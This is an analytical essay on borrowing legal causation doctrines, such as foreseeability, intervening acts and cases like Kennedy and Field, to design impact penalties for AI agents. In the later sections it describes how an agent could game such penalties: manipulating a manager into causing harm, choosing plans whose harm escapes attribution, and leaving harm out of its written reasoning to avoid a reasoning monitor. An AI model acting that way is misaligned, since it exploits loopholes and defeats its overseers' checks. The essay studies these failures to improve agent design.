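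Courts need some cut-off because they have to decide whether a harm was foreseeable. They ask what the defendant ought to have known, which makes ignorance less of an advantage. They also avoid a fixed threshold, as a second case about the Sydney fire shows. The owners of two damaged ships sued, and in 1966 the Privy Council held the operators of the *Wagon Mound* liable. On the evidence in this case, a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small risk of fire. The judges thought that a reasonable person would not ignore even a small risk when preventing it was so easy.

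For an AI agent, "ought to have known" has to become a rule about how much to check before acting. The agent would be justified in searching for a shared folder's users before deleting it, but not in doing a similar search before renaming a private note. A designer could also have a separate program estimate the harm, so that the agent could not lower its penalty by predicting less. Making the agent worse at prediction is a poor solution because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, it needs predictions to avoid side effects.

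### A billion small risks

Cut-offs also fail when an AI system does the same thing many times. Suppose one answer in ten million from a medical chatbot leads to a death that a more careful answer would have prevented. A filter that ignores risks below one in a million would give every answer a penalty of zero, even though a billion answers would lead to about a hundred deaths.

Whether those deaths were foreseeable depends on what conduct we judge. Nobody could foresee a death from one particular answer, but a company that releases the chatbot to a billion users can be almost certain that some will die as a result. The deaths can be foreseeable even though the company cannot know who will die, because even Cardozo's defenders, according to Ramakrishnan, require only that the victim be foreseeable under some general description. The foreseeability test makes more sense when applied to the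 decision to release the chatbot and keep it running, because the company can see patterns across many conversations that no single conversation reveals.

Weighting each harm by its probability works here, because a billion answers that each have a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a death add up to a hundred expected deaths. But it gives the wrong total when the harm comes from actions in combination, as with the twenty-six agents that emptied a shared account. Suppose a navigation app sends a thousand drivers an hour down a side street that ambulances use, and the street jams at four hundred. No single instruction makes a difference, but anyone who looks at the thousand instructions together can easily foresee the jam.

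## Intervening acts and harm done through other people

Many of an AI system's effects come through people who read its advice and then decide what to do. Every driver whom the navigation app sent down the side street, for example, also chose to turn into it. In law, such a decision can be an intervening act, meaning a later act, usually another person's free choice, that can end the first actor's responsibility for the result. Designers need a similar rule because they have to decide whether to count people's responses to an agent as part of its impact.

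### When a later choice ends responsibility

The but-for test alone would make people responsible for a great deal that happens through others. In *R v Hughes* (2013, reproduced in Middle Temple's *Respondent's Bundle R v Trout*), the UK Supreme Court imagined a woman who asks a neighbour to drive her husband home from the station. If the husband dies in a crash on the way, he would have lived but for her request, yet in law she did not cause his death.

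The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions under which a later human act breaks the chain between a defendant's act and the harm. The second person must:

- act after the defendant and contribute significantly to the harm
- act independently of any motive that the defendant supplied
- be seriously at fault, usually by intending the harm or sometimes by being reckless about it (carelessness is not enough)
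- control their own movements, which excludes someone who is asleep or under hypnosis
- be free of threats, natural necessity and the pressure of a legal duty
- be a responsible agent, so not very young, insane or very drunk.

English judges use a shorter test, asking whether the later act was free, deliberate and informed. They also apply it to victims who harm themselves, even if they did nothing wrong.

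Hart and Honoré based their account of the doctrine on everyday speech. They thought that, of all the conditions necessary for an event, we single out only voluntary human actions and coincidences as causes and treat the rest as background. When we trace a harm back to a free choice, we stop there and treat whatever came before it as background too. The judges add the moral reason that the law should treat informed adults of sound mind as able to make their own decisions.

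The encyclopedia gives an example that shows how this doctrine differs from the harm-within-the-risk test. A man sets explosives against a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing that the blast will kill a guard. The fuse goes out. A passing stranger relights it for the pleasure of seeing an explosion, and the guard dies. Under the standard doctrine, the first man did not legally cause the death, although he expected exactly this kind of death. He would be responsible under the harm-within-the-risk test, which compares only the type of harm.

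### A syringe and an unlocked door

The leading English case on victims' choices is *R v Kennedy (No 2)*. *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008) describes how a man asked Kennedy for "a bit to make him sleep". Kennedy warned him not to go to sleep permanently, prepared a syringe of heroin, and handed it to him. The man injected himself and died. In 2007 the House of Lords held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter if the user is a fully informed and responsible adult who freely takes the drug.

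Without Kennedy's help the man would presumably not have injected that heroin that night, so the supply easily passes a but-for test. The ruling also has a narrower basis than the one-word answer suggests, because the question was who caused the injection rather than who caused the death. In *Hughes*, the Supreme Court pointed out that the manslaughter charge depended on Kennedy having caused the heroin to be administered.

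A free and deliberate act does not always break the chain of causation. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a client's house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The thief acted later, freely and with clear fault, but the Court of Appeal still held the decorator liable. The main reason to lock a door is to keep thieves out, so theft was the risk that made leaving it unlocked careless.

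The Restatement (Third) of Torts splits the same rule between two sections. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably gives someone else the chance to do wrong. Section 34 applies the harm-within-the-risk test even if another person's independent act also helped cause the harm.

By this reasoning, an AI agent that leaves a customer database open to the internet is answerable when someone steals the data, but an agent that publishes a bus timetable is not answerable when a burglar uses it to plan a getaway. Both criminals choose freely, so a test of voluntariness can't distinguish the cases. To distinguish them, a designer has to say what was wrong with leaving the database open.

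Two other English cases show how much depends on the state the defendant left the victim in, or found them in. In *R v Wallace* (2018), Berlinah Wallace had attacked Mark van Dongen with acid, leaving him paralysed and in constant pain. In January 2017 Belgian doctors lawfully ended his life at his request. The trial judge ruled that his request and the doctors' acts were free choices that broke the chain of causation, and withdrew the murder charge from the jury. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling. As 6KBW's *Voluntary euthanasia, individual autonomy and the chain of causation* explains, without the injuries he would not have asked to die, and his doctors could not lawfully have agreed. In the encyclopedia's terms, Wallace had supplied the motive. Guildhall Chambers' *Richard Smith QC secures the acquittal of Berlinah Wallace* (2018) reports that she was nevertheless found not guilty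 of murder.

In *R v Rebelo* (2021), the Court of Appeal upheld the manslaughter conviction of a man who had supplied the toxic slimming drug DNP to a woman who died after taking it. He had argued that even if her decision was not fully free and voluntary, the jury still had to consider whether it eclipsed his own gross negligence. Kennedy and Rebelo both supplied a dangerous drug to someone who chose to take it, and the outcomes differed largely because one choice was freer than the other.

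### Restraining people or working through them

An impact penalty needs an equivalent rule, and both obvious ones give bad results. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to report on its suppliers' prices. After reading the report, a manager may cancel a small supplier's contract, which would ruin the supplier. The agent earns 10 points for the report and another 20 if the company saves money by cancelling. The supplier's ruin counts as 50 points of impact, and locking the manager out of the contract system counts as 5. The weight λ is 1.

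| What the agent does | Chance of cancellation | Expected reward | Score if every reaction counts | Score if no reaction counts | Score if only unfree or uninformed reactions count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a fair report | 30% | 16 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Sends a fair report and locks the manager out | 0% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sends a false report | 90% | 28 | −17 | 28 | −17 |
| Sends a true report, worded and timed to play on the manager's anxieties | 80% | 26 | −14 | 26 | 26 |
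| Cancels the contract itself | 100% | 30 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

If every human reaction counts as the agent's impact, the agent does best by locking the manager out. If no reaction counts, it does best by lying, because the manager then does the damage and the agent receives no penalty for it.

Alexander Turner, who helped introduce the stepwise inaction baseline, called the first fault "clinginess". The agent interferes with people, and a powerful agent might take precautions against everyone it could reach.

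The danger may be smaller than it sounds, because restraining people is itself a large change. If locking the manager out counted as more than 9 points instead of 5, the agent would score better by sending the fair report and leaving the manager alone. A penalty that covered human reactions could then discourage an agent from influencing people too much, which most designers would welcome.

But counting every reaction causes other problems. An agent that deflects an asteroid would be penalized for everything people did afterwards, since none of it would have happened if the asteroid had struck. People also react when an agent does nothing. Its engineers would probably decide that the design had failed and try another, so the world where the agent does nothing may contain a different AI system with effects of its own.

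### Turner's fix

Turner looked for a comparison that would isolate the effects the agent is responsible for. Comparing its action with doing nothing works if the agent makes a single choice and nobody responds to it, but once people respond, it attributes their responses to the agent.

Turner's next version kept people's behaviour fixed. In the comparison world the agent does nothing, but everyone else acts as if they had seen it carry out its plan. This fails when the agent's action makes the other person's action possible. Suppose the agent pushes a vase within someone's reach, and that person decides to smash it. In the comparison world the person still tries to smash the vase but can't reach it. The vase survives there, so this version penalises the agent for the other person's decision.

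The final version takes the plan one action at a time:

1. Simulate what would follow if the agent took this action and then stopped.
2. Simulate what would follow if it had stopped just before this action.
3. List the effects that appear only in the first simulation.
4. Penalise those that also occur when the agent completes the whole plan.

The last step protects an agent that pushes a vase off a table and catches it. Stopping after the push would break the vase, but the complete plan does not. The procedure excuses the agent for a vase that somebody else smashes only if both simulations also leave out what that person chooses to do next.

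This penalty gives an agent no reason to restrain people, but the agent can avoid the penalty by getting them to cause harm on its behalf. Turner recognised this and thought the trade-off might be fundamental. The more a measure respects people's autonomy, the less it restrains an agent that can manipulate them. Turner asked how anyone could distinguish, without relying on values, between an agent that forces a person at gunpoint to break a vase and one that does something after which the person decides to break it. Turner had become pessimistic about finding a concise answer that avoids difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

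### Persuasion without lies or threats

Lawyers distinguish Turner's two cases. A person at gunpoint isn't free, so the agent with the gun remains responsible for the vase. A person who acts on a lie isn't informed, so the liar remains responsible too. The last column of the table applies this rule to the supplier, which makes the false report a bad choice for the agent. So far the legal conditions do better than either of the simple rules.

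They do much worse with the true report that plays on the manager's anxieties. Nobody has threatened or lied to the manager, who cancels the contract knowing what will happen to the supplier. The agent scores 26 for this report and only 16 for the fair one. In a passage that the House of Lords adopted in *Kennedy*, the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams accepted that urging people to do something may make them much more likely to do it. But he denied that it causes them to act the way putting a kettle on the stove causes it to boil. On his view, the person persuaded is solely responsible for the act, even when the persuasion is very effective.

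The encyclopedia's condition about motives is stricter, because someone who persuades another person often supplies the motive. But the fair report also gives the manager a reason to cancel. If supplying a reason is enough to keep the agent responsible, the condition covers honest advice as well as manipulation, and the agent would again lock the manager out.

Williams's rule is workable in criminal law because courts can convict a persuader on other grounds. For example, someone who encourages a burglary can be guilty as an accomplice without having caused it. The legal scholar Andrew Simester, like Williams, argues that responsibility in such cases should come through the rules on accomplices. Those rules don't apply when the person who acts commits no crime, as in *Kennedy*, and an impact penalty has no accomplice rule.

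English courts have recently had to decide how much a person must know for a choice to be informed. Peter Farquhar died in 2015, probably from a combination of whisky and a prescribed sedative. Benjamin Field had pretended to be in a caring relationship with him and stood to inherit under his will. A jury convicted Field of murder after the judge told them that giving Farquhar the whisky could be a cause of his death even if Farquhar agreed to drink it, unless he knew that Field intended it to kill him.

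In 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. It relied on the example of a weak swimmer who enters the water because a false friend promises to help if anything goes wrong. The friend's hidden intention makes the swim more dangerous than the swimmer realises, and the judges thought Field's hidden intention had made the drinking more dangerous in the same way.

The Court of Appeal rejected that reasoning in *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026). The swimmer goes in because of the promise, but there was no evidence that Farquhar thought whisky put him in danger or that he drank it because he expected Field to look after him. The judges saw no material difference between Field's conduct with the whisky and Kennedy's with the syringe. They added that secretly giving Farquhar the sedative would be different, because he could not have made an informed decision about a drug he didn't know he was taking.

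The prosecution appealed to the UK Supreme Court, where the issues in *R v Field* (2026) included whether to reconsider *Kennedy*. The justices unanimously dismissed the appeal and held that the trial judge had misdirected the jury on whether Farquhar's decision broke the chain of causation, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*. Field will face a new trial, Maskery reports in *Benjamin Field to face retrial for murder of Peter Farquhar*.

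Under the Court of Appeal's reasoning, a hidden purpose doesn't by itself make another person's choice uninformed. That is a defensible limit on liability for murder, but it would be dangerous to apply to AI agents. The manager in the example would probably want to know that the agent gains from a cancellation, but the agent could withhold this and still treat the manager's decision as free and informed.

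As with the chatbot's billion answers, the agent's influence is visible only in the totals. If the agent sent the fair report to a thousand managers, about 300 would cancel, compared with about 800 if it sent the report that plays on their anxieties. Each manager would be choosing freely by the legal test, but about 500 more suppliers would lose their contracts because of the report's wording and timing.

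This suggests comparing each message with a fair report instead of with silence. The penalty would then apply only to the additional cancellations. The anxious version adds 50 percentage points, so a penalty of 25 reduces its score from 26 to 1. The false report adds 60 percentage points, so a penalty of 30 reduces its score from 28 to −2. The fair report keeps its score of 16 and becomes the best choice, even though the rule doesn't distinguish free decisions from unfree ones. Somebody must still define a fair report, and that is a judgement about how people ought to influence one another.

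### Whom people regard as the cause

In all these examples an AI system influences a person, but the system can also make the later choice itself. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how people judge both arrangements. British and American participants read a short story about an AI system, a user called Henry Brown, and a theft from hundreds of bank accounts. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how far the system and Brown had each caused the losses.

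In the first experiment, with 50 participants, Brown asked the system to "generate money quickly" and the system decided on its own to hack the bank. Participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80 and gave Brown 42. They also blamed the AI more, by 78 to 45. The later experiments varied who chose the illegal method and who carried it out.

| Story | Human's causal rating | AI's causal rating |
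|---|---|---|
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 42 | 80 |
| Human tells AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 |
| AI tells human to hack the bank | about 84 | about 56 |
| AI tells human to make money, human chooses to hack | about 92 | about 26 |

When one party set a harmless goal and the other chose the crime, participants put most of the causation on whoever chose the crime, which fits Hart and Honoré's account of free choices. But when the other party chose to hack, a human who had only set the goal got a higher causation rating (42) than an AI that had done the same (about 26). When one party ordered the crime and the other carried it out, participants rated the human higher in either role.

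Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following orders as having less autonomy than a human in the same position. But part of the reversal may come from their wording, because they call the user "a malicious user" in the story where he orders the hack and not in the one where he makes a harmless request. Such labels don't explain the result of the role swap, where they call the AI "rogue" and participants still rated the human as the greater cause.

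Adding a developer to the story mostly affected the causal rating of the human user, Brown. In one version, the AI chose to hack the bank, the developer had failed to carry out adequate security tests, and Brown had left the system unsupervised while he went shopping. Brown's rating was 38, compared with 51 in a similar story without the developer, even though he had an additional fault in the new story. The AI's rating changed little. When Brown ordered the hack and the developer had released the system knowing that it could suggest attacks on banks, Brown was rated 86, the developer 78 and the AI 54.

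In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. In cases where the AI chose the method, this description reduced the user's rating from 51 to 25, although he had made the same request. A designer who trained an impact measure on judgements like these could therefore change a user's share by describing the system as two components instead of one.

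The ratings also differ from the law in a way that matters for manipulation. Under *Kennedy*, a free and informed choice by the person who acts can end the earlier person's causal responsibility completely. But participants still gave the AI a rating of about 56 when it told a human to hack the bank and the human did so. Most seem to have thought both the AI and the human were causes.

### Current rules and lawsuits

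Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, also takes a graded approach. Under it, Claude should hold direct harms to a higher standard than harms that occur through the free actions of a third party. For example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to someone who later breaks in, though the teacher is not automatically innocent.

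In the supplier example, this would mean giving the manager's reaction a weight between zero and one. At a weight of one half, the fair report scores 8.5, the anxious report 6, the false report 5.5 and the lockout 5. The fair report scores highest at any weight between 0.4 and about 0.73. This result depends on the example's numbers. If locking the manager out counted as no impact, no weight would make the fair report the single best choice.

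Anthropic's constitution addresses manipulation through a separate rule rather than relying on that discount. Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take that as a warning sign. The legal conditions let through the report that plays on the manager's anxieties, but the constitution's rule covers it because the rule applies to the method of persuasion, regardless of who caused the cancellation.

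California has legislated for cases where an AI system makes the later choice. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. Without this rule, jurors who shared the intuitions of Carro and Lagnado's participants might put most of the responsibility on the AI, which has no money to pay compensation. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to the fault of other people.

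Two American lawsuits raise the question of whether a user's own choice counts as an intervening act. The families of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers who died by suicide in 2024 and 2025, sued the companies whose chatbots they had used. Carro and Lagnado write that both had become emotionally dependent on chatbots, Setzer on Character.AI and Raine on ChatGPT, and had told the chatbots about their suicidal thoughts. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act, with exceptions such as cases in which the defendant had a duty to prevent it.

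Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's developer and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict on causation. In a November 2025 filing in the Raine case, OpenAI argued that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's misuse of ChatGPT.

Both boys' ages count against treating their choices as fully free and informed, since the judges in *Kennedy* made exceptions for the young and the vulnerable. The families also have an argument like the one that succeeded against the decorator. If a chatbot is defective because it fails to protect users who say they are suicidal, suicide is the risk that makes it defective, and even a free decision by the user would not excuse the company.

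## Using a test for past liability as a rule for future action

A court applies the legal tests of causation to past events, but an AI agent with those tests in its reward function could choose its plans to suit them. In 1897, Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a U.S. Supreme Court justice, described a similar figure, the "bad man" who cares about the law only as a way to predict what courts will do to him.

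O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use this figure in *Law-Following AI* (2025) to distinguish two kinds of loyal AI agent. An "AI henchman" breaks the law for its user whenever the expected gain outweighs the expected consequences of getting caught. A "law-following AI" refuses illegal acts even when its user orders them. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that governments should require law-following agents in high-stakes settings, especially in government. An agent that subtracts legally attributable harm from its reward is closer to the henchman, because it will break the law when the gain in reward exceeds the deduction.

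### Why borrow from the law

Someone has to choose the norms an agent follows, and at present AI companies mostly do. In early 2024, Google adjusted its Gemini image generator to show a wider range of people, and it produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers in 1943. Critics accused the company of imposing its politics on users. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in a republic the law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values, because elected legislators make it and independent courts review it. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for "legal alignment", designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods.

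Whether to compare a driver with an empty road or with a careful driver is a question about what people owe one another. When the UK Supreme Court chose a baseline in *Tindall*, it published its reasons, and Parliament can change the rule. A company that sets a default action in its training code usually doesn't make the choice or explain it in public.

The law also offers a large record of decided cases. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, points out that machine learning works best with many approved examples, and that statutes and case reports supply both general principles and applications to particular facts. As evidence that lawyers largely agree on the answers, Boeglin cites a figure that U.S. appeal courts affirm more than 90% of trial court decisions. This figure probably overstates the agreement, because appeal judges defer to trial judges on many points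 and uphold some decisions they would not have made.

Negligence judgments are also a skewed sample of human conduct. People rarely sue over a near miss, and they tend to settle the clearest cases. A system trained on these judgments would therefore have thousands of examples of injuries and very few of the precautions that prevented one, but most of an agent's choices are between plans that will probably hurt nobody.

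A third advantage is that courts can settle disagreements about what a rule means, whereas ethics has no equivalent procedure. But an agent that must act immediately cannot wait for a court to rule. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict the ruling instead. U.S. federal judges already do this when they must apply state law that the state's courts have left unclear.

The prediction has to exclude the agent's own influence on the case. If an agent correctly predicts that no court will convict it because it plans to hide the evidence or bribe the judge, that prediction doesn't show that its plan is legal. Some rules also bind officials but almost never come before a court, so there is usually no ruling to predict.

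### What compliance leaves out

None of these writers claims that obeying the law would be enough to make an agent good. O'Keefe and colleagues note that many immoral acts are legal, often rightly, and say that law need not be the only constraint beyond the user's wishes. They also leave open which laws an agent should follow and how much legal risk it may take. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound that is "necessary, but not sufficient". They give supporting users' long-term health and well-being as an example of a goal beyond it.

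Their claims about duties to act are also limited. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, says that legal alignment includes "fulfilling positive legal obligations" as well as avoiding unlawful conduct, but the word "legal" limits this to help that some law already requires. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prisoner whose eyesight will be permanently damaged unless he takes a daily medicine. The U.S. Constitution forbids prison officials to withhold treatment out of deliberate indifference to a prisoner's serious medical needs. If an AI agent ran the dispensary, doing nothing would breach that duty, but the agent would usually have no duty to help a stranger who collapsed outside the gate.

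Boeglin thinks the law is much clearer about what to avoid than about what to do. Boeglin does find positive priorities in public spending laws, which suggest, for instance, that society values supporting people who cannot work. But a particular agent can't learn from a budget whom to help. A designer who wants an agent to help people it has no duty to help still needs to add a separate reward, as Tong and colleagues did.

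### Whether models apply a duty of care

Most legal tests of AI models measure legal knowledge rather than compliance. According to Kolt and colleagues, existing tests of compliance mostly cover narrow subjects such as European data protection rules. Kolt reports that researchers have also tested whether agents commit insider trading, write deceptive marketing or infringe copyright. In some cases, telling an agent to comply with the relevant law improved its behaviour.

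Negligence is harder to test because the standard is what a reasonable person would do, which depends on the circumstances. An informal experiment in 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 for negligence. Each model received five messages in which an imaginary user described a plan or a worry. In one, the user planned to leave plastic bags of broken glass in the dumpster behind an apartment building, and in another, to stop a leak in a friend's roof by hammering new shingles over the old ones.

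One version of each message asked what the model thought, and the other asked for advice based only on the law of negligence. The models answered each version about a hundred times, and the answers were scored from 1 (advising against the plan) to 5 (full approval).

Mentioning negligence lowered the average score by 0.58 points. The largest change was in Claude's average for the broken glass, which fell from 4 to 1. Without the legal prompt, its answers had missed the danger to refuse collectors. Grok scored the roof repair at about 4 with and without the prompt, although the experimenter considered the repair plainly careless.

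In a third message, the user was worried about going outside, having just watched lightning hit a neighbour's oak, which was now tilting towards the neighbour's property. Every model fully approved of staying in. When the user asked only about negligence, the models cited the absence of a duty to rescue, yet their approval fell slightly, to averages between 4.4 and 4.9. The legal rule does not explain the drop. The experimenter suggested that the models were nudging a user who now sounded selfish.

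These results are weak evidence because one person wrote the messages and decided what the law required, Claude graded most of the answers (including its own), and nobody tested the models as agents. Still, the broken glass case shows that a model can apply a duty of care when prompted and neglect it otherwise.

### Plans that keep harm off the record

An agent could apply the causal doctrines perfectly and still use them badly. Suppose a company assigns an agent to win customers from a rival. The agent can earn 8 points by offering a lower price. It also has four plans that would each earn 20 points and do 50 points of harm to other people. From each plan's points, it subtracts only the harm that the doctrines attribute to the agent.

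| Plan | Why the harm might not count | Score | What else a court would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into the rival's computers and copy its customer list | It counts in full | −30 | |
| Ignore orders that the rival's customers send to the wrong address | Omission | 20 | Did the agent owe those customers a duty? |
| Buy a stolen copy of the list that another firm would otherwise buy | It would have happened anyway | 20 | Did the agent know that somebody had stolen the list? |
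| Tell an unhappy employee of the rival what the list is worth | Another person's free choice | 20 | Did the agent mean to encourage a theft? |

The agent avoids the break-in, but it prefers any of the other three plans to the lower price. A search for the highest score will find these plans even if the agent has no malice. If both firms buy copies of the stolen list, the outcome is overdetermined, and neither firm's purchase counts as a cause.

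In such cases, courts also consider duty, knowledge and purpose, which the questions in the last column cover. These can make someone liable where a causal test would not. Under England's Serious Crime Act 2007, for example, it is an offence to encourage a crime while intending or believing that someone will commit it, even if nobody does. Recklessness covers people who knowingly take an unjustified risk without wanting the harm. To use any of these rules, the designer has to find out what the agent knows and what it is trying to do.

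### Reading an agent's mind

O'Keefe and colleagues think courts could infer what an AI agent knows and intends. A court might presume that an agent knows whatever somebody typed into it, and treat its instructions and training as evidence of its aims. It could read the reasoning that many models write out before acting, and perhaps one day examine their internal workings. Judges and juries already infer human intentions from outward evidence. If an agent repeatedly presses a vulnerable person to transfer money, most people will readily say that it intended to get the money.

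Checking an agent's written reasoning for mentions of harm works better after the event than as part of a penalty. If a designer penalises written plans that mention harm, the agent can improve its score by leaving the harm out of its reasoning and carrying out the same plan. O'Keefe and colleagues warn against treating the absence of guilty thoughts in that reasoning as evidence of innocence.

A designer could rely on the agent's predictions instead of its purposes. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a person intends a consequence if they act to bring it about or know that it is substantially certain to follow. In a simple agent with an explicit model of the world, a designer can read the predicted probability directly. If the agent predicts a 99% chance that the unhappy employee will steal the list, the theft counts as intended.

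But if the agent is only 60% sure, the theft doesn't meet that standard, and the agent's purpose matters again. The Restatement's commentary also suggests limiting the rule to harm that threatens a particular person or a small group. Otherwise every large manufacturer would count as intending the accidents that its products are statistically certain to cause. Knowledge also doesn't create a duty, so the agent may know that the misdirected orders will go unfilled and still owe the customers nothing.

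Supporters of legal alignment would reply that an agent should not be trying to minimise its liability. The legal scholar Bryan Casey predicted that profit-seeking firms would build robots to do that. Boeglin answers that legal reasoning itself draws on values outside the law, and that developers can also give AI systems ethical commitments. O'Keefe and colleagues turn to H.L.A. Hart's "internal point of view", the attitude of someone who accepts a rule as a guide to conduct rather than merely weighing the penalty for breaking it. Kolt and colleagues suggest adapting the professional rules that bar lawyers from making frivolous claims.

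An agent with this disposition would refuse the stolen list because it would understand why people object to the trade. That is a better answer than any refinement of the causal test, but it assumes that designers can reliably give an agent the right values, and an impact penalty was meant to work without that assumption. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods cannot guarantee that an agent will obey any chosen set of constraints, including legal ones. A penalty for harm might still be useful as a backstop when that training fails, but it would then be restraining an agent that looks for gaps.

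### Ruin by fair means

Courts also deliberately leave some large harms unattributed. In *Mogul Steamship v McGregor, Gow* (1892), a group of shipowners cut their freight rates to drive a rival out of the China tea trade. The House of Lords held that they owed the rival nothing, because they had used lawful means to protect and extend their business. The maxim that no intended harm is too remote did not make them liable, since it applies only to conduct that is wrongful for some other reason.

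Suppose an AI agent sets prices for a supermarket chain and puts thirty independent shops out of business within a month. An impact measure based on liability would record nothing for the closures if the agent competed fairly, but it would record a £200 window that the chain's delivery robot carelessly broke.

New businesses generally do not have to compensate established firms for lost trade. Customers gain from lower prices, and few newcomers would open if they owed such compensation. A penalty that counted every rival's losses would stop an AI agent from helping anyone start a business. Competition law already forbids some methods of competing, such as certain forms of below-cost pricing by a dominant firm.

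A lawful loss can still be large. Governments often respond to such losses with unemployment benefits and retraining, which an agent cannot provide by adjusting its own penalty. If its owner wants it to hesitate before putting a high street's shops out of business, someone must add that concern separately. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that legislators might extend developers' liability to purely economic losses, but only where an AI agent has acted unlawfully.

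### Who is harming whom

Even where the law recognises a harm, attributing it to one side depends on who was entitled to what. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that harm of this kind is reciprocal. One of his examples was *Sturges v Bridgman* (1879). A confectioner had used noisy machinery for more than twenty years when the doctor next door built a consulting room against the wall. The noise made the room hard to use, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop.

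The machinery and the new room are both but-for causes of the disturbance, because the doctor would have suffered none if either had been absent. Protecting the doctor would harm the confectioner, so the court had to decide which of them should bear a loss.

Suppose the noise costs the doctor £300 a year and quieter machinery would cost the confectioner £200. If the doctor has a right to quiet, the confectioner will buy the quieter machinery, since that is cheaper than paying the doctor to put up with the noise. If the confectioner has a right to make noise, the doctor will offer him between £200 and £300 to buy it. Coase argued that, if bargaining costs nothing, the confectioner will switch to quieter machinery either way, and the right determines only who pays. In practice bargaining is often expensive, so the right can also determine whether the noise continues.

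A baseline has the same difficulty when two warehouse robots need one narrow corridor. If either robot were absent, the other would get through on time, so each counts as a cause of the delay. An inaction baseline therefore penalizes both robots for the same conflict, and we need a right-of-way rule to decide which should have waited.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related argument about governments in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987). In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to sixty hours a week. Sunstein thought the judges' deeper mistake was to treat existing property rights and the existing distribution of wealth as a neutral starting point, though critics usually fault them for interfering too much with elected legislators. Starting from there, the judges saw limiting the hours as interference and leaving them alone as doing nothing.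 But property and contract law had partly created the bakers' weak bargaining position.

By 1937 the Court was using a different baseline, a living wage, against which the absence of a minimum wage favoured employers. In *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*, it upheld a minimum wage for women and described the public cost of supporting underpaid workers as "in effect a subsidy for unconscionable employers".

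*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) is the most direct example of a court treating inaction as a choice. Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease fatal to nearby apple crops but harmless to the cedars. The Supreme Court upheld the order. It said that doing nothing and letting the disease spread would have been "none the less a choice".

An AI agent that administers welfare payments might find that an old error has left a thousand eligible families without money. Measured against an inaction baseline, correcting the error has a large impact and leaving it alone has none. A distance measure that counts only losses would remove the penalty for paying the families, but it would still assign no penalty for leaving them unpaid.

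Boeglin replies to complaints that the law is unjust by saying that people should reform it for everyone, not just for AI. This makes a lot of sense, because an agent that moved money around according to its own theory of fairness would be frightening, and people can plan their lives around known entitlements. Kolt and colleagues agree that letting systems choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law, though they make an exception for laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. These are reasons to use existing entitlements as the baseline in most cases, but they don't make that baseline neutral.

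### Speed, numbers and money

Legislators and judges developed these rules for people, who act slowly and in limited numbers. Kolt worries about billions of AI agents making rapid decisions that are each harmless but destructive together. The sewage from twenty-six mills posed this problem on a small scale, but the court could at least identify the mills.

Kolt notes that the law has dealt for centuries with corporations and governments, which also have abilities that no single person has, and describes its record with them as mixed. These organizations act through employees, who can refuse an order or fear prosecution. O'Keefe and colleagues regard this reliance on human staff as an important protection against tyranny, and think obedient AI agents would weaken it.

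Perfect obedience to the law could also cause trouble, because legislators write many rules expecting officials to enforce them only some of the time. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that will not break the speed limit even in a medical emergency.

Liability rules also assume that whoever causes harm can pay for it. Suppose a company with £10 million in assets runs an AI system that has a 1% chance of causing £1 billion of damage. A £1 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected damage is £10 million, so the precaution is worth its cost. But the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is 1% of £10 million, or £100,000. If it weighs only that liability against the cost of the precaution, it will skip the precaution.

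An impact penalty can avoid this fault because it is counted in points rather than money. The designer can penalize the agent for the full £1 billion, and the agent would then take the precaution. A designer who borrows from tort law should therefore copy how courts measure a loss and ignore what a defendant could afford. But the company chooses the penalty, and its own limited liability gives it little reason to set one that high. Where the stakes are high and lawsuits are a weak deterrent, O'Keefe and colleagues propose requiring developers to show that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it.

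### Which country's law

All of this assumes the designer knows which law to use. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including the law of the place where the agent operates, its servers are, its developer or user is based, or the people it affects live. The choice can change the baseline. If an agent run from England notices a swimmer in trouble on a French beach, English law would generally let a stranger do nothing, but under the French rescue statute a stranger could be imprisoned for failing to help.

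Boeglin sees this variety as partly an advantage, because developers could adapt a system to each country's values instead of imposing one set on the world. Boeglin also warns that some countries' laws discriminate by race, religion or sex. Kolt and colleagues suggest international human rights as one possible limit on what a system should accept from local law.

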